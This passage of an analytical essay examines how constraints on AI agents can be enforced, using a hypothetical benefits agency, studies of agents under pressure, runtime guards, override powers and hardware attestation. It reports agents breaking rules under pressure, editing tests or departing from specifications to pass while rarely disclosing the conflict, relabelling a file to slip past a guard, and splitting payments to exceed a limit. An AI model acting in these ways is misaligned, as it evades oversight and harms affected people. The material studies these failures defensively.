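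A standing instruction can therefore work well, but its effect depends on its wording and on what else the model reads. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested what happens when the limit is left unwritten. An agent at a simulated Hong Kong wealth manager had to email clients who had consented to marketing, while a manager sent six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of recipients. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its system prompt stated the limits, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt described the job only vaguely, although the same law applied in both conditions. Writing the limit down prevented most of the breaches, but the remaining rate would still expose a firm to regulatory action.

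### When compliance means failing the task

A deadline was the most effective pressure on the purchasing assistants. An employee wrote that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers, which needed seven or eight days, were too slow. With the softer wording and a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user requested. Compliance rose to 100% in Qwen 3.5 Flash but reached no more than 45% in any other model.

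The employee's message had ruled out both lawful suppliers, so a good assistant might have declined to choose and referred the matter to someone else. Okamoto and colleagues left such responses out of their percentages by excluding every answer that named no supplier. These answers made up at most 12.7% of any model's runs across the study, so counting them would probably weaken the result but not reverse it.

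*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies *agentic pressure*, the tension that arises when an agent can no longer both reach its goal and obey its constraints. This can happen when time or money runs out, tools keep failing, or a user pleads. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, and after several more searches it books a flight "as an exception". In a version without the urgency, the agent meets the same dead end and refuses.

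They assembled 1,000 such tasks, including 50 medical scenarios of their own, and took the rest from existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use. Their main measure was the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfied, averaged over the steps of a task. A second model read each agent's written reasoning and scored from 0 to 5 how far the agent made excuses for breaking a rule.

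| Model | Constraints met, low pressure | Constraints met, high pressure | Drop in points | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 16.6 | 4.6 |

The baseline is each model's own result under low pressure, which was already poor. GPT-4o missed 29% of its constraints at that level. As the pressure rose, it broke more rules but completed more tasks, with its success rate going from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and completed fewer tasks.

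Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline because capable models construct better excuses. Their results support this only weakly. Llama-3-70B rationalised more than either Qwen model and lost the least. GPT-4o lost 23% of its starting level, about the same proportion as Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the study. It still met more constraints under high pressure than any other model. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan made it slightly less compliant, but the same request made Qwen3-32B slightly more compliant. Comparing five models that differ in size, training and developer can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test would vary how much a single model reasons before it acts.

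The proposed remedy is *pressure isolation*. One model call turns the user's messages and the error reports into a plain summary with the urgency removed. A second call makes the plan using only that summary. Under high pressure, this raised the share of constraints met from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. Both remained well below their low-pressure results. Removing urgency also carries a risk, because in medicine a patient's worsening condition may be the most important information in the message.

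Compliance can also disappear quickly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes a trading task in which eight models kept every rule while their target was achievable. Once lawful trades could no longer meet the target, the average violation rate jumped from zero to 87.5% within one phase of the experiment. A supervisor watching for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning. In another task, three of the eight models obeyed a legal minimum wage however high the target rose.

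### Do newer models resist better?

Most of these models are now at least a generation old. The closest thing to a retest on recent ones is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). Ozer and Nti gave five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. A model could pass every test only by departing from the specification or editing the test file, and they counted either as cheating. Some runs added repeated criticism or a threat of shutdown.

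The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, the Qwen model in 69%, and the DeepSeek model in 65%. Those three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. So progress has been uneven, and newer models are not necessarily more compliant.

Pressure made little difference in this experiment. Ozer and Nti had preregistered their predictions, and the predicted effect of pressure was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses at once. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which gave the specification priority over a conflicting test, had a much larger effect. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 further runs. The original instructions also made acceptance depend on passing every test, so much of what looked like misconduct may have been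 a response to unclear instructions.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar ordering of causes. Across five models, pressure to reach a goal raised the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points on average. Weakening the constraint raised it by 22.8 points, and giving the agent an opportunity for unsafe action raised it by 32.2. Pressure had a larger effect when both other conditions were present, raising the failure rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. If these results carry over, the benefits agency would gain more from a precise rule and narrow permissions than from asking its supervisors to make their requests sound less urgent.

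Even the best results are not a guarantee. Each Claude model in Ozer and Nti's main experiment completed 120 runs, and zero failures in 120 independent runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, the agency would see about 250 failures in a day of 10,000 cases. A much larger test could lower that upper bound, but only for situations like those tested.

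### The case for training constraints anyway

The best argument for trained constraints is that they can cover situations no rule-writer foresaw. Voroshilov's agent cited privacy law that was not in its instructions and declined to accept a note of "verbal" consent. At the benefits agency, software that checks only suspensions would miss one that an agent had relabelled a "payment delay". A model with a general disposition against concealing harm might report the problem instead, even though nobody had forbidden the label.

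When a contractor installs the same model at another agency, the trained constraints also come with it, whether or not anyone there has written a policy or bought monitoring software. The customer cannot turn them off from a settings page, but it may be able to retrain the model if it holds the underlying files. The developer has more control because it can train the next version differently, so the constraints remain at its discretion, much as Anthropic's pledge to pause did.

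Some developers have evidently trained more resistant models than others. In a short account of their study, Petrova and Burden take the model with no catastrophic failures as proof that safety training can resist commercial pressure "when it is deep enough". The result shows that resistance is possible in their scenarios, but they did not examine how any of the models were trained and could judge depth only from the outcome. A developer therefore could not learn from the study what to change to get the same result.

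### From the simulation to the job

Nobody yet knows whether a model that complies under simulated pressure will comply at work. Simulations may exaggerate the danger, since researchers often design tasks with no lawful solution, while a real employee can extend a deadline. They may also understate it, because some models can recognise a test and may behave better during one. A model's own account of its behaviour is a poor substitute for simulations. For example, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's questionnaire.

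Most tests also leave out features of real deployments, such as groups of agents and memory saved from earlier sessions. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents served customers under a fixed $40 limit on total payments. They exceeded the limit in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, they did so by making several payments that were each within an individual agent's authority. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed the problem. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that notes about priorities that GPT-5.6 had saved during earlier, harmless sessions made it more likely to take unsafe actions later. A test that starts with an empty memory cannot detect this effect.

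A study could compare the two settings. Researchers would test ten models under simulated pressure and rank them by how often they broke the rules. Each model would then receive copies of the benefits agency's real cases for a month, with its saved notes and its usual partner agents. The software would record every action the model proposed but execute none, so no recipient would be at risk. Reviewers would label the violations without knowing which model had produced each action. The researchers would then compare quiet days with days when the backlog was high.

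With 10,000 cases a day, even a model that broke the rules once in a thousand cases would produce about 300 violations in the month, enough to compare it with the others. If the two rankings largely agreed, agencies could use the cheap simulated tests to choose a model. Otherwise, a buyer could infer very little from a good simulation score about what the model would do with a real backlog.

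## Can software outside the model enforce the constraint?

A runtime guard sits outside the model, so it applies the same check to a proposed action whatever led the model to propose it.

Suppose the benefits agency's agent concludes that a payment should stop. The agent has no password for the payment system, so it can only send the guard a request naming the action, the recipient and the amount. The guard looks up the policy for that kind of action and the records the policy depends on, such as the date a notice arrived. It then allows the request, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Only an allowed request reaches the payment system. The guard logs every request, along with the policy it applied and the result.

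Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, announced on 2 June 2026 and labelled a public preview, describes a working guard of this kind. The program that runs the agent must request a decision from the guard at eight points, including just before and just after the agent uses a tool. Besides allowing, denying or escalating an action, the guard can attach a warning or return an altered version, for example with personal details removed. An error in the guard blocks the action, as does an escalation that nobody is available to receive. Organisations can write the rules in Rego or Cedar, two languages for expressing permissions as code, an approach engineers call *policy as code*.

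Microsoft's guard keeps no memory between decisions. Given the same request and records, it returns the same answer, so an auditor can rerun a decision to check it. But the program running the agent has to supply all the relevant information each time. To catch a series of small payments that together exceed a limit, as in *EAIR*, such a guard needs the running total with every request. The same program also carries out the guard's decisions, so the guard can't enforce the limit if the program sends a false total or ignores a denial.

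### The notice rule as code

Someone has to decide the details that the agency's rule about notice and review leaves open before a guard can apply it. In the version below, the agency has chosen a 14-day interval and named the records that count as proof. It has also defined the action by its effect on the recipient, so the rule still covers a suspension that an agent calls a "payment delay".

```
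APPLIES TO   any action that makes a payment smaller or later than scheduled
ALLOW IF     the postal record shows that notice arrived at least 14 days ago
             AND the review log holds a signature from a current caseworker
ESCALATE IF  the postal record shows that the notice came back
OTHERWISE    DENY
```

Suppose a recipient's notice arrived on 2 March and a caseworker signed the review on 17 March. On 20 March, the agent sends a request to stop the payment. Both conditions hold, so the guard allows the request.

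Another recipient has moved, and her notice came back. The agent, which has a target for closed cases, has entered "delivered" in the case file, and a busy caseworker has signed the review. The guard checks the postal record rather than the case file, finds the returned letter, and escalates the request, so the payment continues while a supervisor looks for her new address. If the policy had pointed to the case file, the guard would have allowed the suspension and logged it as lawful.

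### Three conditions from 1972

Guards like this predate AI agents by half a century. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared that a user would write a program to read files above his clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's proposal for a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The study first set out the three classical conditions for such a mechanism, although *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) traces the underlying ideas to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning.

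The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can remove the protection. It must also check every access. If some programs skip the check, the system's security depends on those programs too, so they must meet the same standard. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can show that it works in every case.

Commercial computers of the time failed all three. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. That left the operating system as the only protection, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely. Attackers had also broken into it repeatedly.

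The conditions also expose weak points in the agency's arrangement. If supervisors can stop payments from an office screen that bypasses the guard, the guard does not check every suspension. If an administrator can switch the guard off, it is only as tamper-proof as the rules about who may do so. The short policy above is easy to test, but a guard that uses another language model to assess whether a suspension seems reasonable is not, because nobody can test a language model on every possible case. Microsoft's design lets a policy use such a model's output. The guard's final step would still be predictable, but its decision would be only as reliable as that output.

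### Six conditions, one confidential file

Protecting the guard's code is not enough if the agent can alter the records that the guard reads. Abdullah X tested this in an experiment published in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (August 2026), part of a research programme called POLIS.

In each episode, a language model plans work for an organisation called Alpha and holds one of its confidential files. The planner can pass the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only if the planner first gets approval or, in some scenarios, removes the sensitive content through an authorised procedure. The planner can also summarise, translate or relabel the file, but the restriction still applies.

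Sending the file to Beta earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping it inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the episode, and the lower payoffs make staying inside less attractive. Abdullah X combined these four payoffs with six lines of work and four types of scenario, and ran four models through all 96 combinations under each of six conditions, for a total of 384 episodes per condition.

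Three conditions relied on written instructions alone, and two used a guard. The *local guard* checked each action against the file's current permission label. The *provenance guard* checked each action against the file's original permission, plus any later approval or authorised removal of content.

| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
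| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Local guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

In the condition without a rule, the planner was not told to keep files inside Alpha, so the 46 violations measure how often the rewards led it to move files out rather than how often it disobeyed. No violations occurred when the reward for the internal route was 10, but they rose to 20.8% of episodes when it was 2.

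All 22 failures of the local guard came from the 96 episodes in which relabelling or a similar change could switch the file's label from forbidden to allowed. In one failure, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the policy blocked the more valuable external route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. The guard read the new label and let the file through. Within this group of episodes, DeepSeek broke the rule in all 18 of those where the internal route was worth less than 10, even though it would have lost only one point by asking for approval. Mistral Small 4 broke the rule four times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never did.

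Anderson had noticed a similar flaw in the hardware of the Burroughs 6700 computer, which let user programs reach some of the entries that defined a program's access rights. Anderson warned that it would be very difficult to make sure nobody had altered them. The case file in which the benefits agency's agent typed "delivered" has the same flaw.

The provenance guard recorded zero violations, but only a software bug could have produced any other result, because the experiment counted an action as a violation if the original permission forbade it and the guard blocked actions on the same basis. The blocked attempts are more informative because they show that planners can still finish a task lawfully after the guard stops them. Planners tried a forbidden action in 51 episodes and finished the task lawfully in 44 of those.

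The detailed instruction also reduced violations to zero, but it did so because planners who read it never attempted one. It addressed the loophole that the experimenter had built, stating that summaries, translations and relabelling "do not erase the underlying restriction". It also told the planner to use the internal route, request approval or follow the authorised procedure. Another version, which also showed the planner the file's original permission, did slightly worse, so the exact wording may have mattered more than the amount of information.

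The detailed instruction's zero violation rate was also less robust than the guard's. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, planners with the detailed instruction broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes, while the provenance guard still allowed no violations. The instruction may also have made the models too cautious. It ranked last of the six conditions on a score that combined the value of the work with penalties for friction, with 6.2 points against 6.8 for the provenance guard, though the experimenter chose the penalties.

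These results don't settle whether instructions or code work better. Planners given the detailed instruction were told that relabelling changed nothing, whereas planners facing the local guard learned only that it checked the current label, which may have given some of them the idea of relabelling. A fairer test would vary the information and the guard separately, as Abdullah X plans to do. No condition combined the full detailed instruction with the provenance guard, though an agency would probably want to install both.

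The study is a preprint about small, artificial tasks. No episode ran longer than six actions, and the specialist who received a file never did anything with it. The four main models were mostly small and cheap. In a shorter test of the hardest cases, three more expensive models were also vulnerable. The local guard let violations through in 13.9% of those episodes overall and in 25% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%. The model fees for all 5,280 episodes came to about three dollars, so the study would be cheap to repeat on newer models.

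### How far certainty reaches

*The Two Boundaries*, whose author works for the software company Mashin, makes a much stronger claim for structural enforcement. It argues that if every outside action has to pass through a single checkpoint, the system enforces its policy with "mathematical certainty".

The argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. So no software can inspect every possible agent and predict whether it will ever break the agency's rule. On this view, content filters and training can make violations rare but cannot rule them out.

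The proposed solution is to check each request the program makes instead of judging the program itself. The agent's code can only compute and write out requests in a fixed format, and the checkpoint carries out those that the policy permits. Checking whether a request has the required permission is a simple comparison that always produces an answer. The checks added no measurable delay on the author's own system, and a companion paper contains 454 machine-checked theorems about the design.

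Rice's theorem is less relevant here than the paper suggests. A guard that examines each request as it arrives doesn't have to predict what the agent will do later, so the theorem is no obstacle to ordinary guards either. It matters more whether the agent can act without passing through the guard. In the paper's example, a guard covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action has an independent 1% chance of taking an uncovered route. The chance of at least one unchecked action is then 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

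Real gaps are rarely so evenly spread. Suppose the agency has covered every route except the office screen. A single coverage percentage would not show that only agents with access to the screen can bypass the guard, or that an agent using the screen every day bypasses it every day.

Complete coverage is also hard to achieve. The paper concedes that engineers cannot add it to an existing system as an extra layer, because most agent frameworks would need rebuilding to stop the agent's code from reaching the outside world directly. Anderson gave much the same warning about adding security to the computers of 1972. Several test environments that companies had built to contain AI agents failed to contain them in 2026, so a claim of complete coverage deserves independent testing.

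Complete coverage guarantees that every action is checked, but not that every outcome is lawful. The local guard in POLIS checked every action and still let through 22 violations. The paper's own example has a similar weakness. In it, an agent hides sensitive data in a web address and sends it out through a browsing tool that no filter monitors. A single checkpoint would check the browsing request, but if the policy permits browsing and does not examine what the address contains, the data still gets out.

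A guard cannot enforce some rules even if its coverage is complete. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies software can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to the summary in Basin et al. (2012), the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the program complied, and a violation must occur at a definite point in that sequence. "No suspension within 14 days of notice" qualifies, because the guard can block the early suspension. "Every appeal eventually gets an answer" does not qualify, and a guard that can stop an agent from acting still cannot make a caseworker write a decision.

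A legal standard such as "proportionate" is hard for software to enforce because nobody can list in advance all the facts that bear on it. The agency could replace the standard with a threshold and forbid suspensions for suspected overpayments under $200. A software guard would apply that threshold perfectly, but the threshold is a different rule from the standard. It would protect someone who steals $150 a month under each of five names, and it would let the agency suspend benefits to a man in intensive care over a suspected overpayment of $201.

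"Fair" is harder still, since it often describes a pattern across thousands of cases. A guard that examines one request at a time may find no unfair suspension to block. It could track how often the agency suspends people from different groups, but someone would have to choose the groups and decide whether to equalise the rate of suspensions or of mistakes, which can conflict. *The Two Boundaries* sensibly leaves fairness outside its scope.

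### Scores in place of rules

Where nobody can write an exact rule, a guard could use a statistical score. *Beyond Model-Centric AI* (Al Shehri, 2026) proposes a "governance gate" between a model's output and its release. The gate checks whether the output has the right format, whether records show which model and data produced it, whether the case resembles the training data, and how confident the model is. It combines the results into one score and, depending on that score, releases the output, adds a flag and an explanation, or blocks it.

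Al Shehri tested the gate on a model that detects credit-card fraud, using 227,845 earlier transactions for training and 56,962 later ones for evaluation. To imitate unfamiliar cases, Al Shehri multiplied the figures in some transactions by a set factor and added random noise. The gate caught 99 of 100 such cases when the factor was eight, 14 when it was three, and 2 when it was two. It caught 16 of 38 erroneous outputs.

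The gate is therefore much better at detecting strange inputs than wrong answers. If the benefits agency's model misjudged a family whose file looked ordinary, the suspension would probably get a good score. The gate also checks only that the records about a model and its data are present, so a complete but false record would pass. Al Shehri suggested that the software that creates each record should also sign it cryptographically, but did not test this.

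In the study, the same checks found 104 faulty outputs whether they ran before or after release, but running them before release reduced the estimated cost of released errors by 82%.

Al Shehri measures a gate's efficiency by dividing the cost of the errors it intercepts by the cost of running it, including the cost of wrongly blocked outputs. Without the check for unusual cases, the gate's interception rate fell from 99% to 1%, yet its efficiency rose from 58 to 480 because a gate that intercepts so little costs almost nothing to run. Tuning the gate for efficiency also reduced the weight on record-keeping to zero. An agency under budgetary pressure could therefore report high efficiency while its gate missed nearly all errors. Al Shehri recommends setting a minimum interception rate before looking for savings.

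A gate can also break down. When it failed on 1% of requests, a fail-open version released 575 outputs unchecked, and a fail-closed version withheld 574 correct ones. Al Shehri concludes that neither setting is a safe default unless someone has decided which error is worse. The benefits agency can fail closed fairly safely, but a hospital that uses a model to raise alarms about its patients cannot, because a patient could die if an alarm is withheld.

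### Safeguards the user can see

A safeguard can be visible to the user or hidden. Anthropic tried both in June 2026. The system card for Claude Fable 5, as first released on 9 June, described safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that visibly switched the user to another model. However, the company wrote that its safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models "will not be visible to the user", as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Claude would keep answering these requests, but less effectively. The methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal computation, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid accelerating developers willing to break its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

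Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Anthropic withdrew the silent version within 48 hours, after a "massive negative reaction". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June. Anthropic now visibly switches such requests to an Opus model as well.

In high-stakes deployment, hiding a safeguard by giving a worse answer instead of a refusal will usually do more harm than good. It can make the safeguard harder to evade, because users who would rephrase a refused request may not realise there is anything to work around. But honest users who trigger the safeguard by mistake don't realise it either. They may act on a bad answer that looks like the model's best, when a refusal would have led them to look for help elsewhere. An engineer might put the weakened code into a hospital's scheduling system, and a researcher testing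 the model's ability might publish the wrong result. The company also hears less about its own false alarms, because users can't appeal against a decision they can't see.

An operator can still keep part of a safeguard private. The benefits agency could tell every recipient which rule permitted a suspension without publishing the patterns its fraud model detects.

How much to tell the agent about the constraint is a separate decision. Planners in POLIS could recover from a block because they learned of the denial and could try something else, but describing exactly what the local guard checked may have helped some of them get past it. Abdullah X found a milder side effect in an experiment where four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity and no request could exceed 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and had the group's welfare as their goal, 2 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when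 the cap was hidden, and 16 did so when it was visible. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero. A visible limit can become a target, so an agency that tells its agent about a 14-day minimum may find that most suspensions happen on day 14.

### Translating the law and finding the gaps

It is still unclear how much of the law a guard could apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* offers criteria for choosing suitable rules, but lawyers can disagree about whether a provision is precise. Researchers could study this by giving the same benefits regulations to ten pairs, each made up of a lawyer and a programmer, with the pairs working separately. Each pair would either write a policy for a provision or mark it as unsuitable for a guard. The researchers would then run the policies on 1,000 cases that a tribunal had already decided.

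If the pairs agreed with one another and with the tribunal, the provision would be a good candidate for a guard. If they disagreed with one another, a human should probably keep making the decision. The most dangerous result would be ten matching policies that contradicted the tribunal, because the pairs would all have replaced the law with the same simpler rule, and comparing their code would not reveal the mistake.

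Coverage in live systems is difficult to measure because a guard's log does not record what bypassed the guard. Hired attackers can find gaps, but Anderson pointed out that if they fail to break in, we still don't know whether the system is secure. A better method is to compare the log with a record that the guard does not produce. The agency's bank, for instance, has its own list of stopped payments. If the bank listed 6,200 in a week and the guard had allowed only 6,050 suspensions, at least 150 had bypassed it. Investigators could trace the route each one took, and repeating this at twenty organisations would show which routes operators most often miss.

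This works only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere, as a stopped payment does, and a copied file may leave none. To detect copying, researchers could plant fictitious recipients in the agency's database, with names and addresses that appear nowhere else. If one of those names later turned up on an outside server, the researchers would know that either the guard did not cover the route the data took or its policy failed to stop the transfer.

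## Who can suspend a constraint, and when should they?

Anyone who can edit the policy file for the benefits agency's guard can cut the notice period from 14 days to one. But somebody has to be able to change or suspend the rule. Suppose investigators find on a Monday that a criminal group has opened 600 claims in the names of dead people, each due to pay $300 that Friday. If the agency has to send notices that nobody will read and then wait 14 days, it loses at least $180,000.

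An *override* is an authorised, recorded suspension of a constraint. It would let the agency stop those 600 payments while the notice rule still protected everyone else. It matters who holds this power, because it would also let a minister's office skip the notices to clear a backlog.

### Five possible holders

If the vendor holds the power to suspend a constraint, a minister who wants to drop caseworker review has to ask a company outside his chain of command. That protects the rule from political and budgetary pressure inside the agency. But at this agency, the contractor's fee gives it a reason not to protect the notice period. Vendor control also gives a private company a say in public decisions, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. It can also leave the agency stuck if the company goes bankrupt or can't be reached outside business hours.

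The deployer, here the agency, knows its own cases, can act within minutes, and can refuse a contractor who wants shorter notice. But the agency is also under direct pressure from the minister's promise, the budget cut and the noon deadline. If its director can change the policy alone and without anyone else knowing, the rule is a discretionary safeguard, however good the software is.

A regulator has no backlog to clear and earns no fee, so it resists operational and commercial pressure better than organizations that do, but it is slower. The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents blur this division, which could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise enforcement requires. A regulator that had to approve urgent overrides would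 need that expertise at all hours. If it had only two officials to review 40 requests a day, it would probably approve nearly all of them.

The power to suspend a constraint can also be shared by two parties who must both agree, such as the agency and an ombudsman who represents recipients. Pressure on only one of them is then not enough to suspend it, but the two can deadlock if one is absent or withholds consent to gain something else. Hardware that accepts only signed policies can stop an administrator from secretly changing the rule, but it can also keep a bad rule in force when everyone on site wants to change it.

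Tightening a rule need not require the same permission as loosening it. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a veto over the military use of AI research, which could stop a use but not authorize one. A committee could halt the transfer or deployment of a system when a predefined trigger occurs, such as credible evidence that someone will turn it into a weapon. The committee would decide collectively, with an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation, and people from affected communities would have votes equal to those of the technical experts. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile actors could capture such a committee.

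The mathematical model adds little support. In a chain of six institutions without a veto, the enforceable share of responsibility is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets that share to 100% by definition, so it can't be evidence that a veto makes responsibility enforceable. The asymmetry is still useful for the benefits agency. Any caseworker could be allowed to halt the agent, while shortening the notice period would require signatures from two different institutions.

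### Two keys under the same pressure

How much protection does a second signature add? Suppose each keyholder wrongly approves an improper request with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, both approve with probability *q*². If the errors have correlation *r*, the probability is

```
P(both wrongly approve) = q² + r·q(1 − q)
```

The extra term comes from the definition of correlation. Each keyholder's decision is yes or no, with variance *q*(1 − *q*), so a correlation of *r* raises the chance that both wrongly approve by *r* times that variance.

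With an illustrative *q* of 0.1, one keyholder approves 100 of every 1,000 improper requests. Two keyholders both approve 10 if they are independent, but 64 if *r* is 0.6. In the second case, adding the second key removes only 36% of the failures instead of 90%, because the second keyholder approves 64% of the improper requests that the first approved.

Keyholders' decisions become more correlated when they share a source of pressure or information. If the agency's director and her deputy hold the keys, the minister who appoints them can pressure both, and they will probably read the same briefing. An ombudsman with a separate budget would be less exposed to that pressure. The agency could also reduce the correlation by having the ombudsman check the postal record herself before she learns what the director decided. Even two officials who often disagree in a quiet month may agree on everything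 in the week after a fraud scandal, when improper requests are most likely.

Repeated requests also weaken the protection. If two independent keyholders together wrongly approve 1% of improper requests, and the minister's office submits a new one every week, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 41%. If they wrongly approve 6.4%, it is about 97%. These figures assume that each week's decision is independent of the last, which overstates the minister's chances if an ombudsman who refuses once tends to keep refusing. Even so, a refusal should be recorded and should bind the agency until the facts change.

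Requiring a second key also blocks some overrides that should happen. If each keyholder wrongly refuses 10% of proper requests, two independent keyholders together block 19% of them, because either can refuse. The agency could instead appoint three keyholders and require any two to agree. If each independently makes the wrong decision on 10% of proper requests and 10% of improper ones, this arrangement approves 2.8% of improper requests and blocks 2.8% of proper ones. Compared with requiring both of two keyholders, it gives up some safety for a large gain in availability, and the agency can still approve an override when one keyholder is ill.

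### How hardware can hold a policy in place

Signatures are of little use if an administrator can install an unsigned policy and hide the change. *Attestation* addresses this by providing cryptographic evidence that a particular piece of software or policy is running on a particular machine. The benefits agency could use it as follows.

1. When the guard's server starts, a security processor inside it computes a fingerprint of the guard's program and policy file. Changing 14 days to 13 produces a completely different fingerprint.
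2. Before accepting any instruction, the payment system sends the server a new random number.
3. The security processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that stays inside the chip.
4. The payment system checks the signature using a matching public key, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A valid signature means that a genuine chip produced it, and the random number rules out a copy of yesterday's answer.
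5. The payment system compares the fingerprint with those of policies that carry the required signatures. If none matches, it refuses the guard's instructions.

An administrator could still edit the policy file, but the payment system would then reject every suspension, so payments would continue as scheduled. Attestation doesn't protect against a bad policy, a false postal record or an office screen that bypasses the guard. Someone must also decide whose signatures to accept.

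*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design of this kind. Each advanced AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could report on how the owner uses the AI chip or block any use that breaks a set of rules. If someone tried to open the case, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

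The rules arrive as signed updates. Depending on the configuration, an update could need the signature of the chip's owner alone or those of a group of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that a device should accept an update only if enough of the designated parties have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different parties, and an update could also change the rules for accepting later ones. Allowing changes to those rules needs care, because a coalition that once gathers enough signatures could remove the other signatories.

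Governments are the main intended users of these mechanisms. Two rival states might each want proof that the other has not trained a model with more than an agreed amount of computing, without showing inspectors how their own models work. Some of the mechanisms would also suit smaller settings. In a *binding commitment*, the owner locks a device to a rule for a fixed period and cannot release it early. If the benefits agency locked in the notice rule for a year each January, it could not give a minister an exception in March by changing a setting. The investigators with 600 fraudulent claims could not get an exception either, unless the locked rule included an override procedure.

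An authority can also keep the power to stop a device by issuing it licences that expire. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner who controls a machine's connections can block a signal to stop but cannot forge a renewal. Because the device stops working without a renewal, whoever issues the licences has great power over the owner. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline set of computations that the device would always permit. But if the baseline contained a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

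Much of this existed only on paper when they published in April 2025.

| Component | State in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attestation on processors and AI chips | On sale, but on AI chips not yet for work spread across several of them |
| Tests that keep the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer | Prototype |
| Verifiable records of how a developer trained a model | In development at two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab |
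| Guarantee processor for AI chips | Design, with existing open-source security chips as a possible starting point |
| Tamper-proof case for AI chips | Design, with no applicable standard |
| Rule changes that need several states' signatures | Design |

Petrie and Aarne want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimate that building it into new chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the process would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, and changing the chips' built-in software faster still, but with weaker protection. An attacker with physical access can disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, and a chip without defences may then accept unapproved software.

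The proposal also relied on US export controls to create early demand, in particular a January 2025 framework that set security requirements for data centres abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that framework.

A chip cannot detect what people do with its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses, which runs the same computation whether the user means to fix them or exploit them. They also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be used to oppress people, and they would require several major states to approve each rule. By the two-key arithmetic, this requirement protects strongly only while those states want different things.

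### Whether to stop when a check is missing

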